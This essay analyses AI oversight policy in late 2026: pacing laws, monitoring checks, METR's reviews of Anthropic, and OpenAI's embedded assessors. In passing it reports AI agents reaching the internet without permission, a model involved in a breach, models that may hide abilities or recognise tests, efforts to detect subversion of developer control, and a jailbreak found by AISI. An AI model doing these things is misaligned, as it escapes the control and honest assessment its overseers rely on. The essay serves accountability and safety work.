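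Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something stricter on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

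The 90-day wait is a temporary precaution that applies by default, so nobody has to prove danger for it to begin. Its value depends on what testers can finish in that time. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, well within the wait. Of the outside assessments under way or about to start at OpenAI, one takes six weeks and another takes four months, so the second would overrun. The law would also have to specify what happens on day 91 if the evidence is still ambiguous. If the developer may simply proceed, the burden of proof returns to the government. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on itself.

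OpenAI's 30 November proposal for a shared monitoring check would require developers to hold off on further gains in capability until a model passed. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the weight of that burden depends on the pass mark, which OpenAI hasn't set. If a monitor catches 45% of planted harmful actions, the model passes at a mark of 40% and fails at 60%. The result also depends on who plants the actions, because a developer could meet almost any mark by planting ones that are easy to catch.

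| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | The state must show that a developer broke the law or its own framework | The release can go ahead |
| RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same | The release can go ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The release can go ahead |
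| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Nobody for the first 60 to 90 days, then unsettled | Much stronger models wait before they help build others |
| OpenAI's monitoring check | Proposal | The developer must show that people can monitor the model | Further gains wait, if the pass mark is strict |

### Too self-serving or too weak

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have been received coolly outside Anthropic. They may fare better in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist one.

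David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The phrase means that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, and the charge has a serious argument behind it. Resident evaluators and outside tests may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and if every company has to wait, the leader may keep its lead. From the other side of politics, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

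Lawmakers can deal with the first problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does for its main duties. The effect on the leading developer is less clear than the charge implies, because only a developer with a much stronger model would have to wait, and its rivals could catch up in the meantime. Regulatory capture seems a greater danger in details such as who chooses the evaluators, who sets the pass marks and which state laws a federal law overrides. Amodei may be the wrong person to settle those details, even if he is right that a law is needed.

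Safety advocates make the opposite complaint about Anthropic's October bill. The Next Web reports that they called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It also reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Some critics quoted by Tech Times UK go further, saying the bill would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

There is a reasonable case for putting the burden of proof on the government. Officials who can block a model on suspicion can misread a test or punish a company they dislike, and a court is a good protection against both. But the case is much stronger for a long ban than for a short pause. A law could let a regulator impose 30 days of strict oversight on reasonable suspicion, then require it to convince a court if it wants longer. The law would need to stop the regulator from renewing the order on the same evidence. The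 developer would also have a reason to produce evidence within those 30 days.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

All of these arrangements rely on an estimate of the risk, usually the developer's. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, only if a major part of its argument is that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

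The policy requires outside review only when the public version of a report omits important information and the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research. The trust can also ask for a review. Anthropic has sought some reviews that the policy didn't require, mostly from METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of frontier models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's view of that section of the August report, which covers the risk that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The reviewers saw the internal version of the report but nothing else, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after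 Anthropic's comments.

METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

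The risk from a model can be low even when nobody knows much about its aims. Suppose the chance that a model has dangerous aims could be anything up to 20%, the chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe is 0.1%, and safeguards would stop half of the attempts. The risk is then at most 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.01%. If the next model has a 5% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other figures stay the same, the maximum rises to 0.5%. Agreement that today's risk is low therefore shouldn't count for much when a company asks to relax oversight of a stronger model.

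Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of the same gaps. It lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is the model family being assessed, so its review can at best supplement a human reviewer's. Self-reports can still contain unwelcome facts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one of the report's disclosures as a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

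In May, METR had also accepted an Anthropic conclusion but rejected the argument for it, when reviewing an earlier report on AI that automates research (METR, 2026). Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its size and wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research.

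METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much better access in the autumn, is less reassuring. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had to show that the models hadn't crossed it, METR's finding would be enough to apply the stricter rules. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model is past the research threshold only once Anthropic concludes that it is.

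Better access also gave METR more evidence that it couldn't publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say that it had relied on redacted material. Readers can therefore see how sure METR is, but they can't check much of its reasoning.

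### What a reviewer doesn't see

An outside evaluator can test a model well and still learn little about how the company uses it. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach, after OpenAI's communications and legal staff approved the text. OpenAI had given METR the model, including a version without its usual restrictions, along with its raw reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. That list doesn't include OpenAI's own test runs, where an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before. The day after METR published, a security tool flagged one of those runs.

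A government evaluator can have a similar problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerability, but AISI could not properly test the final safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks.

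In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses these ties, and its reviews suggest that they haven't stopped it from criticising Anthropic. But Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, and METR has no such power over Anthropic.

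### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
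| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and examine internal tests, transcripts and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also has to approve each person and pays for computing power and workspace. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

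Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can then tell readers whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access requests that OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

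The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This would cover models like the research model in the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce found such a model misbehaving, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential to the agreement. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something,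 but not what it was.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx values talking to employees because they can point out what an assessor has missed, which matters most for harms nobody has listed.

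OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged embedded evaluation, but falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. The assessors will still see much more than METR saw in June, and they agreed to disclose publicly what they couldn't see, so by early 2027 readers will be able to judge how much the limits mattered.

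### When the payer produces the evidence

Oversight takes up a developer's staff and computing power and slows its work, and the developer also runs the tests that could justify less oversight. This conflict of interest can distort the risk estimate even if everyone is honest. Suppose an evaluation team makes 20 mistakes, ten that make a model look safer and ten that make it look more dangerous. Colleagues who hope to release the model recheck the alarming results carefully and correct eight of those ten mistakes, but they correct only two of the reassuring ones. The final report then contains eight reassuring mistakes and two alarming ones.

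An outside reviewer can reverse some of that, but often starts from the developer's evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

A developer's veto over which reviews are published can mislead readers even if the developer rarely uses it. If each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, there is an 83% chance that at least one will, and the developer can publish only that review. Requiring developers to announce each review when it begins would help outsiders notice any that are never published.

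Refusing payment removes only part of a reviewer's dependence on a developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, but that companies give it access and free use of their models. A reviewer that offends a developer could lose both. Anthropic's policy addresses this problem by barring reviewers with a financial interest in the company and letting reviewers criticise it as long as they keep its secrets. The trust, not the executives, makes the final decision on who the reviewers are.

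Regulators could go further and take the choice of reviewer away from developers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Half the plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. AI reviewers have nothing as dependable as a pollution meter, so rechecking their work would be harder, but a common fund and random assignment would be just as easy to set up.

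### Four remedies on one case

Suppose the payments agent's true risk is twice the limit. Reviewers found two harmful changes in 3,000, and the team that runs the agent wants to switch to light oversight.

A reporting duty would not prevent the switch, because the regulator would hear about the agent only after someone noticed an incident. The duty would mainly help with later decisions, since incident reports from many companies would eventually show how often agents like this one fail.

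The company could prevent the switch by committing in advance to keep the engineers until it had 7,500 clean changes. It can still rewrite that commitment, as Anthropic did with its own policy, so the commitment works best if someone else must approve any revision or if revisions apply only to later systems.

An outside reviewer might notice a problem the team had missed, such as measuring recall with faults that were unusually easy to spot. If true recall is 40%, the two findings suggest about five harmful changes in 3,000, more than three times the limit. But the reviewer can only advise. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles also ask assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. Waiting is sensible for a security flaw, but it delays the warning if the agent is already running with light oversight.

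Someone with separate authority to stop the agent could refuse the switch even if the team wanted it. That person would be nearly useless without the other three remedies, because they would have only the team's account to rely on. They may also be too cautious if they are blamed for every disaster but get no credit for the savings, so someone should review their refusals as well as their approvals.

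A company can separate these roles without a new law. The payments company could give the decision to its head of audit, who reports to the board, and let that person choose which changes the reviewers sample. It could also fix the review budget for a year, so that the team running the agent gains nothing that year by finding fewer problems.
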